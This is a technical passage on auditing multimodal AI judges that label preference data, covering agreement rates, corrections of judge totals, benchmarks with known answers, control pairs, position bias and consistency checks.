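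Dai, Chen and colleagues (2024) compared GPT-4o's preferences between generated videos with crowdworkers' preferences in *SAFESORA*. Their setup couldn't feed video to GPT-4o, so they gave it a few still frames from each clip. Agreement was low and moved towards 50% as they added frames. It was lowest on questions that depend on change over time, such as which video is more informative. GPT-4o agreed with people much more often on whether a video was harmful, probably because a single frame is usually enough to tell.

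Newer judges can process video and sound directly but still do slightly worse than people. In *AVENUE* (2026), 13 annotators checked Qwen3-Omni's judgements of edited videos with sound. Gemini-3.1-Pro, one of four other judges in the study, did about as well as Qwen3-Omni.

| Audit | Judge | Human–judge agreement | Human–human agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Li and colleagues, general prompts | GPT-4V | 76% | 76% |
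| Li and colleagues, red teaming | GPT-4V | 71% | 69% |
| *Devils in Question Relay*, audio captions | GPT-4.1 | 89% | 93% |
| *Devils in Question Relay*, video captions | GPT-4.1 | 87% | 90% |
| *AVENUE*, edited video with sound | Qwen3-Omni | 67.0% | 71.1% |

These rows aren't a ranking of the judges, because the tasks differ so much. GPT-4.1 and the human annotators both had reference descriptions of what each caption should and shouldn't mention, which makes comparing captions far easier.

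A small gap in agreement can also reflect a larger gap in accuracy. If errors were independent and there were no ties, the *AVENUE* figures would mean that people are right 82% of the time and Qwen3-Omni 76%, so the four-point gap in agreement would be a six-point gap in accuracy. Leave-one-out agreement, a second measure in the same study, also shows a wider gap, with 79.2% for people and 72.5% for Qwen3-Omni. This measure usually compares each labeller with the combined verdict of the other annotators, so one person's mistakes matter less.

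When an audit reports how often annotators upheld the recorded label, the result depends on how many of them had to agree. *Empowering Reliable Visual-Centric Instruction Following in MLLMs* (2026) counts a pair as valid only if both of its annotators prefer the chosen answer, and 80% of pairs passed. Even if every label were correct, two independent annotators who were each right 90% of the time would both uphold only 81%. *VideoJudge* (2025) instead reports how often both annotators rejected the label, which was 4.4% of the time on 250 pairs of video answers from the range of quality where its labels were least certain.

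Human labels from an audit can also help a team choose its judge. *Order Is Not Layout* (2026) collected expert labels for 2,400 randomly sampled outputs of image generators and ran four vision-language judges on the same outputs. Agreement with the experts, measured by kappa, ranged from 0.81 for Qwen3-VL-8B to 0.47 for a model built as a critic.

### When annotators can see the label

Spangher, Peale and colleagues (2026), in *DOCKET*, used AI models to label public comments on proposed US regulations. One of the researchers checked a sample of labels from eleven steps while able to see the model's label, and agreed with 97 of the 102 they could decide (95%). In one of these steps, a model decides whether two claims make the same point. The researcher agreed with seven out of seven of those decisions. When an annotator checked 52 of them without seeing the model's answer, the two agreed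 86.5% of the time.

Anchoring would explain the difference, because people who see an answer first tend to stay close to it. Seeing the label also changes the question from "which is better?" to "is this label acceptable?", and either label is acceptable for a near-tie. Suppose 30% of pairs are near-ties and the judge labels them at random. An annotator who sees those labels could accept them all, while one who doesn't would disagree with half, which would lower measured agreement by 15 points.

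The *DOCKET* figures are too small to prove this on their own. If true agreement were 86.5%, seven agreements out of seven would still happen 36% of the time. The blind sample was also balanced across the judge's verdicts, which may have made it harder.

In *Do Multimodal LLMs See Before They Read?*, an author who could see the judge's label accepted 718 of 719 decisions. A second AI judge that saw only the question, the true answer and the model's answer agreed with the first judge on 90.2% of 1,799 decisions. The second judge surely made some mistakes of its own, so anchoring on the visible label can't explain the whole gap. Still, I would put little weight on an agreement rate near 100% from an annotator who saw the labels. A blind audit can also produce very high agreement when the answers are easy to check. In *Grounded or Guessing?*, an annotator who had not seen the judge's verdicts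 matched them on 98.3% of answers.

### Correcting a judge's totals

A judge's errors can badly distort the totals calculated from its labels. *Teaching Vision-Language Models to Decline* (2026) measured how often models answer as if they had seen an image they were never given. For one model, a judge that read only the text put the rate at 74.1%, and a judge that also saw the images put it at 44.8%. Two blind annotators, with a third to settle their disagreements, found a lower rate than either judge did.

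A small human-labelled set can correct such totals. The judge biased toward long answers, for example, reversed 40% of short answers' wins and so put their share at 42% instead of 70%. Correcting this requires the judge's accuracy in each direction. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, use a formula that Rogan and Gladen published in 1978 for medical screening tests:

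θ = (p + q₀ − 1) / (q₀ + q₁ − 1)

Here θ is the true share of comparisons in which the short answer is better, and p is the share in which the judge picks the short answer. The judge's accuracy is q₁ when the short answer is better and q₀ when the long one is. In an audit of 200 pairs, people would prefer the short answer in about 140. The judge would agree on 84 of those, so q₁ is 0.6, and on all of the other 60, so q₀ is 1. Since p is 0.42, the corrected share is 0.42 / 0.6, or 0.70.

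Lee and colleagues' formula gives an interval of about 60% to 80%, which is enough to show that short answers usually win. The 200 human verdicts alone give a narrower interval, 63% to 76%. The corrected estimate is less precise because dividing by q₀ + q₁ − 1 magnifies the uncertainty about the judge's accuracy.

A corrected judge beats human labels alone only if it is accurate enough. Lee and colleagues' condition requires at least 85% accuracy from a judge that is equally accurate in both directions, even in the most favourable case, where the true share is one half. None of the seven judges they tested met the condition on Chatbot Arena, where users vote between two chatbots' answers, though stronger ones such as Claude Opus 4.6 came closer. Even GPT-4.1-mini met it on AlpacaEval, an easier benchmark.

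This method doesn't require the audited pairs to have the same mix of winners as the full dataset, so a team can collect extra examples of whichever kind it is less sure about. But the judge's two accuracies must be the same in both sets. If the judge does much worse on medical scans than on street scenes, one value of q₁ won't fit both, so *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026) offers a version with separate strata. *Noisy but Valid* (2026) uses the same two accuracies to build a hypothesis test with a controlled false-positive rate.

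### How much human work a correction can save

Another method, the difference estimator, takes the judge's total and adds the average gap between human and judge verdicts in the audit. In the length example this gives 0.42 + 0.28 = 0.70. Dorner, Nastl and Hardt (2024), in *Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier*, prove that a weighted version of this method is the most precise unbiased estimator available for yes-or-no verdicts on random samples. Their proof starts from the Cramér–Rao bound, which sets a minimum variance for any unbiased estimator. It follows that n human labels, with any number of judge labels added, are worth at most

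n / (1 − ρ²)

human labels alone, where ρ is the correlation between the human and judge verdicts. In the length example ρ² is 0.31, so 200 human labels become worth about 290.

Dorner and colleagues show that when a judge marks a model's answers as right or wrong, and is correct no more often than the model, ρ² can't exceed ½. No correction can then reduce the number of human labels needed by more than half. For example, if the model and the judge are each right 95% of the time, the judge at best flags all of the model's wrong answers and an equal number of right ones. In that case ρ² is 0.47, and the human labels are worth 1.9 times as many labels used without the judge. A judge that approved every answer would also be right 95% of the time, but it would save no human labels.

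In the paper's experiments, the saving in human labels stayed below a factor of two except when the leading models of 2024 judged a much weaker one. A more accurate judge can save more, up to a factor of four if it makes half as many mistakes as the model it judges.

Dorner and colleagues also prove that a high agreement rate does little to limit bias. With 76% agreement, a judge could overstate one model's win rate by 24 points and understate another's by 24. In the worst case, it would rank two models in the wrong order even though their true win rates were almost 48 points apart.

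These corrections don't fix individual labels. After the audit, the developers know that short answers win about 70% of the time, but the reversed labels are still in the training data, and the formula doesn't identify them.

### Small slices and changing judges

A random sample contains few examples of anything rare in the dataset. If medical scans made up 2% of the data, a sample of 200 would include about four, and there is a 9% chance that it would include one or none. If the judge were wrong on half of the scans, a dataset the size of VLFeedback would contain about 4,000 wrong labels on scans, but the audit would find roughly two, among nearly 50 disagreements. Even if the annotators agreed with the judge on all four scans, the confidence interval for its agreement on scans would run from 51% to 100%. A team would have to audit about 10,000 randomly chosen pairs to get 200 scans.

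Stratified sampling solves this for slices the team knows about. The team divides the dataset by some feature, draws a fixed number of pairs from each part, and reports each part separately, as Li and colleagues did with the red-teaming prompts. For an overall figure, the team weights each part's result by that part's share of the data. If agreement were 50% on 200 scans and 77% on 200 other pairs, the overall estimate would be 0.02 × 50% + 0.98 × 77%, or about 76%. Pooling the 400 pairs without weights would give 63.5%.

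The same caution applies to a published audit that is stratified but reports an unweighted overall figure. *Generation Navigator* (2026) sampled image pairs from four bands, based on how far apart the automatic reviewer had scored the two images. The reviewer agreed with people on about 70.3% of the pairs where neither side called a tie. The figure would probably be higher on a dataset with fewer close pairs.

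An audit also goes out of date when a provider updates the judge, a developer edits its instructions, or the policy starts to produce new kinds of output. *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy-Violating Content with ML-Assisted Sampling and LLM Labeling* (Dobi, Manickavasagam and colleagues, 2026) describes a system at Pinterest that draws a new sample of posts every day. A multimodal model labels the posts for violations of the site's rules, and people check a random subset of them. The researchers also retest the model on a fixed set of expert labels, which they refresh periodically.

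Violations are rare, so the system is more likely to pick posts with many views or a high risk score from another model. It then divides each post's contribution by its chance of selection, which keeps the estimate unbiased. For the same number of labels, the sample contained 6 to 11 times as many violations as one chosen by views alone. Favouring risky posts too strongly makes the estimate less precise, because a few posts with very large weights dominate it. In a simulation, raising the risk score to the fourth power made the interval 2.9 times as wide as using the score unchanged.

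Dobi and colleagues warn that when a category is rare, false positives can make up a large share of what a model flags. If 0.1% of views go to violating posts and the model wrongly flags 0.1% of the other views, about half of the views it flags are not violations. A judge that flags rare faults in a preference dataset would have the same problem despite its high overall accuracy.

### Different instructions, different results

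The agreement rate also depends on what the team asks the annotators to value. *Helpful or Safe?* re-scored 500 random pairs from UltraFeedback, using reward models instead of people. Two general-purpose models agreed with the dataset's labels on 73.0% and 74.6% of pairs, but the second model, ArmoRM, also produces a separate safety score, which agreed on only 45.2%. An auditor could therefore report that about three quarters of the labels are right or that fewer than half are, depending on whether helpfulness or safety comes first. However, 45.2% is only a little below chance, and many ordinary prompts raise no safety question, so some of the safety verdicts may be close to arbitrary.

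Human preferences show the same conflict. Dai and colleagues asked crowdworkers separately which of two videos was more helpful and which was less harmful. On potentially harmful prompts, the two answers contradicted each other 53% of the time. The volunteers who audited VLFeedback's red-teaming prompts gave a single overall verdict, while GPT-4V's label came from an equal-weighted average of three scores. Some of the 29% disagreement may come from volunteers weighting safety differently, and the overall verdicts don't show which cases those are and which are GPT-4V's mistakes.

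## Tests on pairs whose answer is already known

An audit can begin only after the judge has labelled some pairs, and people must review each pair in it. A team can also test a judge before it labels any of the dataset, using pairs whose correct label is already known. These pairs come from experts, from questions with an answer key, or from good outputs that have been deliberately spoiled. The team can reuse them for every new judge and prompt, but they are never exactly the pairs in its own dataset.

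### Expert labels and answer keys

Yasunaga, Zettlemoyer and Ghazvininejad (2025) collected 5,211 pairs for *Multimodal RewardBench*. For general questions and captions, two randomly chosen models each wrote an answer. Three annotators marked each answer as correct or incorrect and picked the better one. The researchers dropped pairs when the annotators split three ways or most of them called a tie.

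Exam and maths questions have answer keys, so the researchers had one model answer each question ten times, then paired an answer that matched the key with one that didn't. Because both answers came from the same model, a judge couldn't use differences in style between models to tell them apart. A model can reach the right answer through bad reasoning, so experts, paid $250 an hour, read the reasoning behind each matching answer. The researchers threw out about 40% of the samples because the reasoning was flawed, even though the answers matched the key.

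In February 2025 the best judges scored 72%:

| Category | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Gemini 1.5 Pro | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|
| General correctness | 62.6% | 63.5% | 62.6% |
| General preference | 67.8% | 67.7% | 69.0% |
| Exam knowledge | 73.9% | 66.3% | 72.0% |
| Maths | 68.6% | 68.9% | 67.6% |
| Code | 65.1% | 55.5% | 62.1% |
| Social bias | 76.8% | 94.5% | 74.8% |
| Toxicity | 60.6% | 58.2% | 58.8% |
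| Short visual questions | 85.6% | 87.2% | 87.2% |
| Overall | 72.0% | 72.0% | 71.5% |

Claude and Gemini had the same average score, but Gemini scored almost 18 points higher on social bias and almost 10 points lower on code. The bias items pair a photograph of a person with a question, such as whether the person is rich, and the correct answer is always "unclear". A judge that simply favors cautious answers would do very well on them. The toxicity items ask whether a meme is mean, and no judge did much better than random guessing.

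The overall score also depends on the mix of questions. Short visual questions make up 23% of the benchmark and raise the average. On the two general categories, which most resemble the long answers in VLFeedback, all three judges were right only 65 or 66% of the time. A team can instead weight each category's score by that category's share of its own data. If 70% of its pairs were general answers, 20% exam questions and 10% code, Claude 3.5 Sonnet's expected accuracy would be 67%.

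### Pairs that other judges got wrong

To build a harder test, *VL-RewardBench*, Li, Wei and colleagues (2024) had four small vision-language models judge pairs from existing preference datasets, including VLFeedback, three times each in random order. They kept the 3,785 pairs where all four models disagreed with the recorded label. People then removed pairs with wrong labels, two incorrect answers, differences of style only, or poor images, which left 932. So when all four models disagreed with the label, the pair was usually flawed.

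The researchers added 318 reasoning pairs using a different method. Larger models wrote answers of similar length, GPT-4o drafted the labels, and people checked those labels against the answer key.

Qwen2-VL-7B, one of the four small models, scored 28.3% on the finished benchmark. This is far below chance, as one would expect on a test made largely of pairs it had judged wrongly. Gemini 1.5 Pro had the highest overall accuracy, 67.2%, but Gemini models scored above 95% on randomly drawn pairs with the same mix of tasks. It would therefore be a mistake to use the benchmark's 33% error rate in the formulas for label noise.

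Li and colleagues conclude that perception limits judges more than reasoning does. GPT-4o-mini, for example, misjudged 67.9% of the pairs that depended on whether an object was in the picture, the same kind of mistake GPT-4V made about the ear tags. The average error rate on reasoning pairs was 41.8%. But most of this gap could come from how the test was built, because the perception pairs were chosen for having fooled small models and the reasoning pairs were not.

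### Scores in 2026

*Visual Preference Optimization with Rubric Rewards* (Yu, Hong and colleagues, 2026) ran newer judges on both benchmarks in April 2026. It also used MLLM-as-a-Judge, a general benchmark from 2024.

| Judge | Multimodal RewardBench | VL-RewardBench | MLLM-as-a-Judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 4.6 Opus | 82.2% | 74.4% | 71.4% |
| GPT-5.4 | 81.9% | 78.3% | 70.4% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 88.8% | 86.5% | 66.6% |
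| Qwen3-VL-30B | 75.8% | 65.5% | 70.7% |
| Qwen3-VL-30B with checklists | 82.1% | 73.5% | 69.1% |

The public version of Multimodal RewardBench has no toxicity pairs, because the licence on the memes doesn't allow the researchers to share them, which leaves the 4,711 pairs that Zhang and colleagues count. Without toxicity, the best scores of 2025 would have been about 73%, so the missing pairs explain very little of the improvement. Scores on the public version also don't measure whether judges have got better at recognising toxic content.

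Gemini 3.1 Pro may owe part of its lead to having been trained on the test data. Yu and colleagues omit averages that include scores possibly contaminated in this way, and they omit Gemini's averages over the first two benchmarks. On the third, Gemini did worse than Qwen3-VL-30B, a much smaller open model. Leaked test data would explain this pattern, but so would a real difference in what the benchmarks measure. A team can avoid the problem by keeping some of its own test pairs unpublished.

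The last row of the table shows how much the prompt matters. Yu and colleagues gave Qwen a checklist for each question, with reference answers that stronger models had helped to write, and its accuracy on Multimodal RewardBench rose by six points. Asking it instead to reason step by step lowered its accuracy to 72.5%. A team should test the exact combination of model, prompt and reference material it plans to use, because a published score for the model alone could be off by several points in either direction.

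### Multimodal RewardBench 2

The successor benchmark also covers generated images. Hu, Askari-Hemmat and colleagues (2025), in *Multimodal RewardBench 2*, collected 1,000 pairs for each of four tasks:

| Judge | Text to image | Image editing | Mixed text and images | Visual reasoning | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 74.4% | 74.9% | 76.4% | 79.5% | 76.3% |
| GPT-5 | 70.5% | 73.8% | 74.4% | 70.2% | 72.2% |
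| Qwen3-VL-32B | 64.1% | 67.3% | 70.5% | 56.6% | 64.6% |
| GPT-4o | 60.3% | 65.0% | 61.5% | 51.9% | 59.7% |

In March 2026, *MJ1* reported 77.0% accuracy for a judge trained from Qwen3-VL-30B, which had scored 58.5% without the extra training. Hu and colleagues put human accuracy above 90%, but that figure applies only to clear cases, because they had removed pairs on which the annotators disagreed widely or had no clear preference. Only about half of the pairs remained. On VLFeedback's unfiltered pairs, people agreed with each other 76% of the time.

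Another filter removed pairs that the researchers considered too easy. Before any person saw the pairs for the first three tasks, nine AI judges compared each one in both orders, and the researchers dropped it if at least 90% of the verdicts agreed. But judges can also agree because they all make the same mistake, and the filter removes those pairs too, so a bias shared by all nine would be hard to find with this benchmark. VL-RewardBench is better suited to finding shared mistakes because its filter kept the pairs that every small judge got wrong.

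The averages hide some large differences:

- **Same model or different models.** Gemini 3 Pro was right on 79.7% of text-to-image pairs when two different models had made the images, but on only 70.4% when one model had made both. Developers often sample both outputs from the policy they are training, so the lower figure is the relevant one for them.
- **Answers with pictures.** Some reasoning pairs set a text-only answer against one that included images. GPT-5 was right 88.2% of the time when the better answer had images and 38.9% of the time when it didn't. For Gemini 3 Pro the gap was 17.9 points.
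- **Type of edit.** The supplement to *Multimodal RewardBench 2* (2026) gives Gemini 3 Pro 84.6% on edits that add a lot of text to an image, but 68.5% on edits that combine several images.

The benchmark doesn't cover safety. For video, audio and 3D objects, teams can use Jin and colleagues' test set, which spans nine tasks.

### Spoiled images

For many faults, the quickest way to get a pair with a known answer is to damage a good output. Chen, Du and colleagues (2024) did this in *MJ-BENCH* to test judges of generated images. They masked a hand, face or other body part and had an image model redraw it badly, or they blurred the picture. For some of the safety pairs, they instead started with an explicit image and painted something harmless over the offending part. The pairs for alignment (how well an image matches its description) came from existing datasets, and people checked them.

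| Judge | Alignment | Visual defects | Safety, ties counted as wrong | Safety, ties left out | Equal scores across groups |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 61.5% | 97.6% | 35.3% | 100.0% | 65.8% |
| GPT-4V | 66.1% | 90.4% | 26.5% | 97.6% | 79.0% |
| Gemini Ultra | 67.2% | 55.7% | 13.1% | 95.1% | 55.6% |
| LLaVA-1.5-7B | 22.0% | 12.4% | 24.8% | 50.2% | 83.7% |

(The alignment and defect columns also count ties as wrong.)

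These judges date from 2024, but the table still shows how much the handling of ties can affect a score. GPT-4o's safety score is 35.3% if ties count as errors and 100% if they are excluded. It evidently called about two thirds of the safety pairs a tie and judged the rest correctly. If a team drops ties from its dataset, as VLFeedback did, such a judge would produce accurate safety labels but relatively few of them.

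For the last column, Chen and colleagues showed the judge pictures of people who differed in age, race, gender and so on, and asked how likely each was to have a certain job. A pair counted as correct if the two scores were nearly equal. LLaVA-1.5-7B did best on this test and very poorly on almost everything else. A judge that gave every image the same score would get every pair right, so the result is worth little without evidence that the judge can tell good images from bad ones.

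Position bias can also ruin a test. InternVL, an open model, was right on 75.8% of alignment pairs when the better image came first and 34.8% when it came second.

### Spoiled answers

Written answers are just as easy to spoil, for example by changing an object, a colour or a count, deleting a warning, or making the last sentence contradict the first. In *VIABLE*, Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026) had Claude Sonnet 4.6 insert errors from a list of 12 types into reference answers to questions about videos, leaving the rest of each answer unchanged. The questions were the kind a blind person might ask an assistant.

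The people who build such a test also have to check it. Two of the researchers looked at 200 spoiled answers and found the intended error in 94.8% and an unintended one in 6.8%. If the 5.2% without the intended error were no worse than the originals, even a perfect judge would have to guess on those pairs and would score about 97% overall.

The judges fell far short of that limit. GPT-5.4 chose the good answer in both orders on 65.4% of pairs, compared with 25% for random guessing. On another 13.7% it chose the same position both times, so its accuracy in a single order was about 72%. Claude Sonnet 4.6 chose the good answer in both orders on 50.2% of pairs, although it had inserted the errors itself. Qwen3-VL-8B did so on 27.5%.

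Some planted errors are too easy to catch, but others are hard. GPT-4o scored 97.6% on mangled hands and blurred pictures and 61.5% on alignment. That gap is consistent with planted errors being too easy, although a mangled hand may simply be easier to notice than a missing object. In *VIABLE*, when Zhao and colleagues asked judges to name the planted error, GPT-5.4 and Claude did especially badly on omitted evidence, internal contradictions and failures to ask for clarification. A useful set needs errors like these as well as swapped colours. Zhao and colleagues warn that natural mistakes may still be subtler and more tangled together.

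Spoiled answers can also test for one suspected bias. Zhao and colleagues padded good answers with over a hundred redundant characters. MiniCPM-V4.5-8B chose the padded version in both orders 80.3% of the time, and GPT-5.4 did so 2.9% of the time. A judge that passes this test might still have a length bias that leads it to prefer a long wrong answer to a short right one. To test for that, a team would have to write pairs in which the longer answer is wrong.

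The "good" answer in each pair needs to be better than the other one. GPT-5.4 preferred its own answer to the reference answer on 94.2% of pairs, whichever was shown first. Zhao and colleagues count this as self-preference, but some of GPT-5.4's answers may well have been better than the references.

### Training a judge on synthetic pairs

In *Self-Improving VLM Judges Without Human Annotations*, Lin, Hu and colleagues (2025) used pairs of known quality to train a judge as well. They began with Llama-3.2-11B, a small open model, and about 100,000 questions about images.

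1. For captions and long answers, the model wrote two responses and then altered details in one of them, such as numbers or the positions of objects. The unaltered response counted as better.
2. For questions with short answers, the model answered 16 times. The most common answer counted as better, provided that it came up at least five times, and a randomly chosen different answer counted as worse.
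3. The same model judged each pair in both orders and wrote out its reasoning. The researchers kept the reasoning only if the verdict was right both times.
4. They trained the model on the reasoning they had kept, and repeated the process with the improved judge.

After four rounds, the judge's average score on VL-RewardBench had risen from 38.3% to 53.8%. (The paper's abstract gives 51% for the trained judge.) On Multimodal RewardBench it rose only from 49.9% to 53.9%. The gains were largest where the synthetic pairs resembled the test:

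| Category | Before | After four rounds |
|---|---|---|
| VL-RewardBench, general | 29.7% | 50.3% |
| VL-RewardBench, invented details | 30.4% | 51.4% |
| VL-RewardBench, reasoning | 54.9% | 59.6% |
| Multimodal RewardBench, short visual questions | 56.5% | 68.9% |
| Multimodal RewardBench, safety | 31.7% | 32.9% |

The safety score hardly changed, which isn't surprising because nobody had asked the model to write biased or toxic answers for the training pairs. Within general correctness, Lin and colleagues found that accuracy rose from 54% to 64% on questions from VisIT-Bench but fell from 58% to 52% on captions from NoCaps. They suspect that the NoCaps photographs are more varied than the training images.

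The most common answer is sometimes wrong, but pairs built from it worked better for training than pairs built from the real answer key, partly because more of them passed the filter in step 3. In training, many correct pairs can outweigh a few wrong ones. The same method would suit a test poorly, because a judge would lose marks for correctly rejecting a common wrong answer.

### Does a good score predict useful labels?

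There is some evidence that a judge's score on pairs with known answers predicts how well it picks answers on other tasks. Li and colleagues had two models write eight answers to each question in an exam benchmark, MMMU-Pro, and had six judges pick the best one. Judges with higher VL-RewardBench scores picked better answers, with correlations of 0.95 and 0.91. When GPT-4o did the picking, one model's accuracy rose from 35.7% to 52.5%.

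With only six judges, however, the 95% interval around a correlation of 0.91 would run from about 0.4 to 0.99. Some of the reasoning pairs in VL-RewardBench also come from MMMU-Pro, so the two measures overlap. Hu and colleagues ran a similar experiment with seven judges and four tasks, removed the overlapping pairs for one task, and still found correlations above 0.8. These results support using a benchmark to choose between judges, but a team still needs an audit to estimate the error rate on a particular dataset.

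### Planting known pairs among the real ones

Test results, like audit results, go out of date when the model or the prompt changes. A team can catch such changes by mixing control pairs with known answers into every batch it sends for labelling. The Pinterest team's repeated tests on a fixed set of expert labels serve the same purpose.

Suppose the judge got 90% of the controls right when the team approved it, and each batch of 10,000 real pairs includes 200 controls. If its accuracy stays the same, the judge will get about 180 right, with a standard deviation of √(200 × 0.9 × 0.1), or 4.2. The team might stop labelling whenever the judge gets 167 or fewer right, which is about three standard deviations below 180. That would happen by chance in roughly 0.3% of batches. If an update cut the judge's accuracy to 80%, the team would stop in about 91% of batches. With only 50 controls and a similar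 threshold, they would stop in about 30%. The 200 controls add 2% to the cost of labelling.

Using the same controls every time makes the check more sensitive, because the team can compare verdicts pair by pair. An update might correct ten verdicts and spoil ten others, which leaves the number correct at 180 but changes 20 verdicts. Even an unchanged judge varies a little between runs, so the team should first run it twice to see how many verdicts normally flip.

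The controls should go through the whole pipeline, and the team should check the labels that end up in the dataset. This exposes processing faults as well as changes in the judge. The controls should also look like ordinary pairs and, as in a stratified audit, include enough examples of each important category.

Afterwards the team should remove the controls from the training data so that it can use them later to test the reward model. It also needs to write new controls as the policy's outputs change, because a judge could get every old one right and still mislabel the new outputs.

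## Consistency checks and agreement between judges

Control pairs measure a judge's accuracy only on pairs that have reference labels. For the other pairs in a batch, a team can ask the judge about each one twice, in slightly different ways. If the two verdicts contradict each other, at least one is wrong. The team can also compare the judge's verdicts with those of a second judge.

### Swapping the order

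The most common check is to show the judge each pair in both orders. This exposes a judge that always picks the second answer, because its choice changes on every pair when the order is swapped. But a judge that always prefers the longer answer picks the same one both times, so it passes even if many of its verdicts are wrong.

*Becoming Experienced Judges* (2025) swapped the answers in VL-RewardBench and in 1,000 pairs from Multimodal RewardBench. Both tests have reference labels, so the results show how many errors survive the swap:

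| Judge | Test | Same verdict both times | Right both times | Wrong both times |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | VL-RewardBench | 80.1% | 52.9% | 27.2% |
| GPT-4.1 | Multimodal RewardBench | 86.3% | 74.7% | 11.6% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | VL-RewardBench | 88.8% | 69.6% | 19.2% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | Multimodal RewardBench | 92.5% | 82.0% | 10.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | VL-RewardBench | 49.0% | 32.7% | 16.3% |
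| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Multimodal RewardBench | 48.2% | 41.9% | 6.3% |

GPT-4.1 gave consistent verdicts on 80% of the VL-RewardBench pairs, but a third of those verdicts were wrong. The benchmark is unusually hard, so this error rate should be lower on ordinary data.

Position bias may not be the main cause of Claude's low consistency. When a judge picks a different answer in each order, exactly one of its verdicts is right, so its accuracy in a single random order should be the "right both times" share plus half of the inconsistent share. For GPT-4.1 on VL-RewardBench, this gives 62.9%, which matches the measured figure exactly. For Claude, it gives 58% and 68% on the two tests, but the measured figures were 47% and 54%. Many of Claude's replies must have picked neither answer, or the software couldn't read them. A team that gets a low consistency score should look at the raw replies before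 concluding that the judge is at fault.

### Position bias in multimodal judges

Recent measurements range from almost no position bias to a bias that decides most verdicts, sometimes within one family of models.

In *When the Judge Acts*, Seo (2026) had Qwen3-VL-4B pick the best of three or four generated images for each of 300 prompts, and repeated each choice with the images in three different orders. The judge picked the first image 49% of the time, where chance would give 28%, and reordering changed its choice on 60% of the prompts. Replacing the labels A, B, C and D with arbitrary codes didn't remove the bias. A judge can also depend on the order without favouring any position overall, as the larger Qwen3-VL-8B picked the first image 27% of the time, close to chance, but still changed its choice on 43% of the prompts.

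In *TASTE* (Zhu, Hirsch and colleagues, 2026), six open models compared posters, logos and other graphic designs. Depending on the model, between 44% and 87% of verdicts followed the position of an image instead of its content. For Qwen3-VL, this share fell from 78% to 68% to 46% as the model grew from 4 to 8 to 32 billion parameters. However, its agreement with professional designers stayed at 53% or 54%, because the larger model's order-independent verdicts matched the designers' choices less often.

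Video judges have the same problem, as does at least one judge of robot tasks. *MEDit-Bench* (2026) compared videos edited by people with videos edited by AI. The judge preferred the human edit 55.6% of the time when it came first and 20.2% when second. A researcher who used only one order could have concluded that people were better editors than AI or much worse, depending on the order. The effect is smaller in *EditReward* (2025), where Gemini 2.0 Flash was right on 55.3% of pairs when the better image was on the left and 50.2% when on the right.

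In *Lost in Translation*, Laskar, Islam and colleagues (2026) tested 15 open models on VL-RewardBench in 25 languages. They measured position bias as the difference in accuracy between the original and the reversed order. The bias was 56 points for InternVL-3.5-2B, 36 for Qwen3-VL-4B and 2.5 for Qwen3-VL-8B. On questions about charts, no model's bias was above 6.2 points.

The low chart figures may reflect the dataset more than the judges. If the better answer comes first in half of the pairs, a judge that always picks the first answer is right 50% of the time in both orders, so its measured bias is zero. Counting how many verdicts change when the answers are swapped avoids this problem.

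### What to do when a verdict changes

If swapping the order of two responses changes the judge's verdict, a team can drop the pair or record it as a tie. Alternatively, it can query the judge only once per pair, with the responses in random order, and accept the noise. The best choice depends on how many verdicts stay the same after the swap.

Suppose a share k of the verdicts survive the filter and the rest are effectively coin tosses. The coin tosses add random errors at a rate of (1 − k)/2, so by the earlier formula n unfiltered labels are worth about k²n of the surviving ones. Filtering leaves kn labels, which makes the data 1/k times as valuable. But it also doubles the number of queries, and the team could use the extra queries to label new pairs instead. If unlabelled pairs are plentiful, filtering is the better use of the queries only when fewer than half of the verdicts survive.

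Seo's results fit this rule. People had rated the images from 0 to 1 for how well they matched the prompt. On the 40% of prompts where the 4B judge chose the same image in all three orders, its choice scored 0.141 higher than a random pick. On the other prompts, its choice scored slightly lower than a random pick, so dropping them made sense. The 8B judge still beat a random pick by 0.068 on the prompts where its choice changed, so dropping those would have discarded useful decisions. For the 4B judge, voting across the three orders was a reasonable compromise that raised its average gain over a random pick across all prompts from 0.039 to 0.065.

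Swapping the images changed the 4B judge's choice on 54% of the prompts where the images' ratings differed most, compared with 63% of those where the ratings were most similar. The changes were therefore not limited to near-ties, where errors do little harm.

### Repeating the query

Sending a judge the same query again measures how random its answers are, but doesn't detect a consistent bias. In *MEDit-Bench*, repeated runs in one order were highly consistent, even though reversing the order moved the result by 35 points.

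In *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (Rao and Callison-Burch, 2026), GPT-5.6 Luna gave the same verdict on 71 of 82 repeated items. Perplexity's Decider, a model that returns probabilities instead of written answers, repeated every verdict. The Decider's consistency doesn't make it more accurate, because a deterministic model also repeats its mistakes.

Taking the majority of several replies from a judge removes some randomness, but usually not much of the error. *Becoming Experienced Judges* found that GPT-4.1 scored 62.7% on VL-RewardBench with a majority of five replies and 62.9% with a single reply. On Multimodal RewardBench, taking the majority raised accuracy from 80.8% to 82.8% but used five times the compute.

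### Looking for cycles

If a judge prefers A to B, B to C, and C to A, no ranking of the three outputs fits its verdicts. Suppose the true order is A, B, C and each verdict is wrong with probability e, independently of the others. A cycle appears if only the A–C verdict is wrong, which has probability e(1 − e)², or if only the other two are wrong, which has probability e²(1 − e). The total is

cycle rate = e(1 − e)

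The cycle rate is easiest to interpret next to the rate for random verdicts, because even a judge that tosses a coin would produce cycles in only 25% of triples, compared with 9% for a judge that is wrong 10% of the time. Zhu and colleagues compare their designers with random rankings in this way. If five people ranked four images at random, the majority preferences would contain a cycle for about 21% of prompts. The designers' majorities contained one for 6% to 15%, depending on the criterion.

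*TrustJudge* found that Llama-3.1-70B, when used as a judge, violated transitivity (the rule that forbids cycles) in 15.2% of cases. A different way of scoring and comparing answers cut the rate to 4.4%.

Some datasets can't fail the test. GPT-4V gave each answer in VLFeedback a numerical score, and numbers always have an order, so labels derived from those scores contain no cycles even if every score is wrong. The judge that prefers longer answers also passes. For the judge that always picks the second output, the result depends on how the team orders the outputs in each pair. If it sees A–B, B–C and A–C, it picks B, C and C, which is consistent with ranking C first, B second and A third. If the last pair is C–A instead, it picks B, C and A, which is a cycle.

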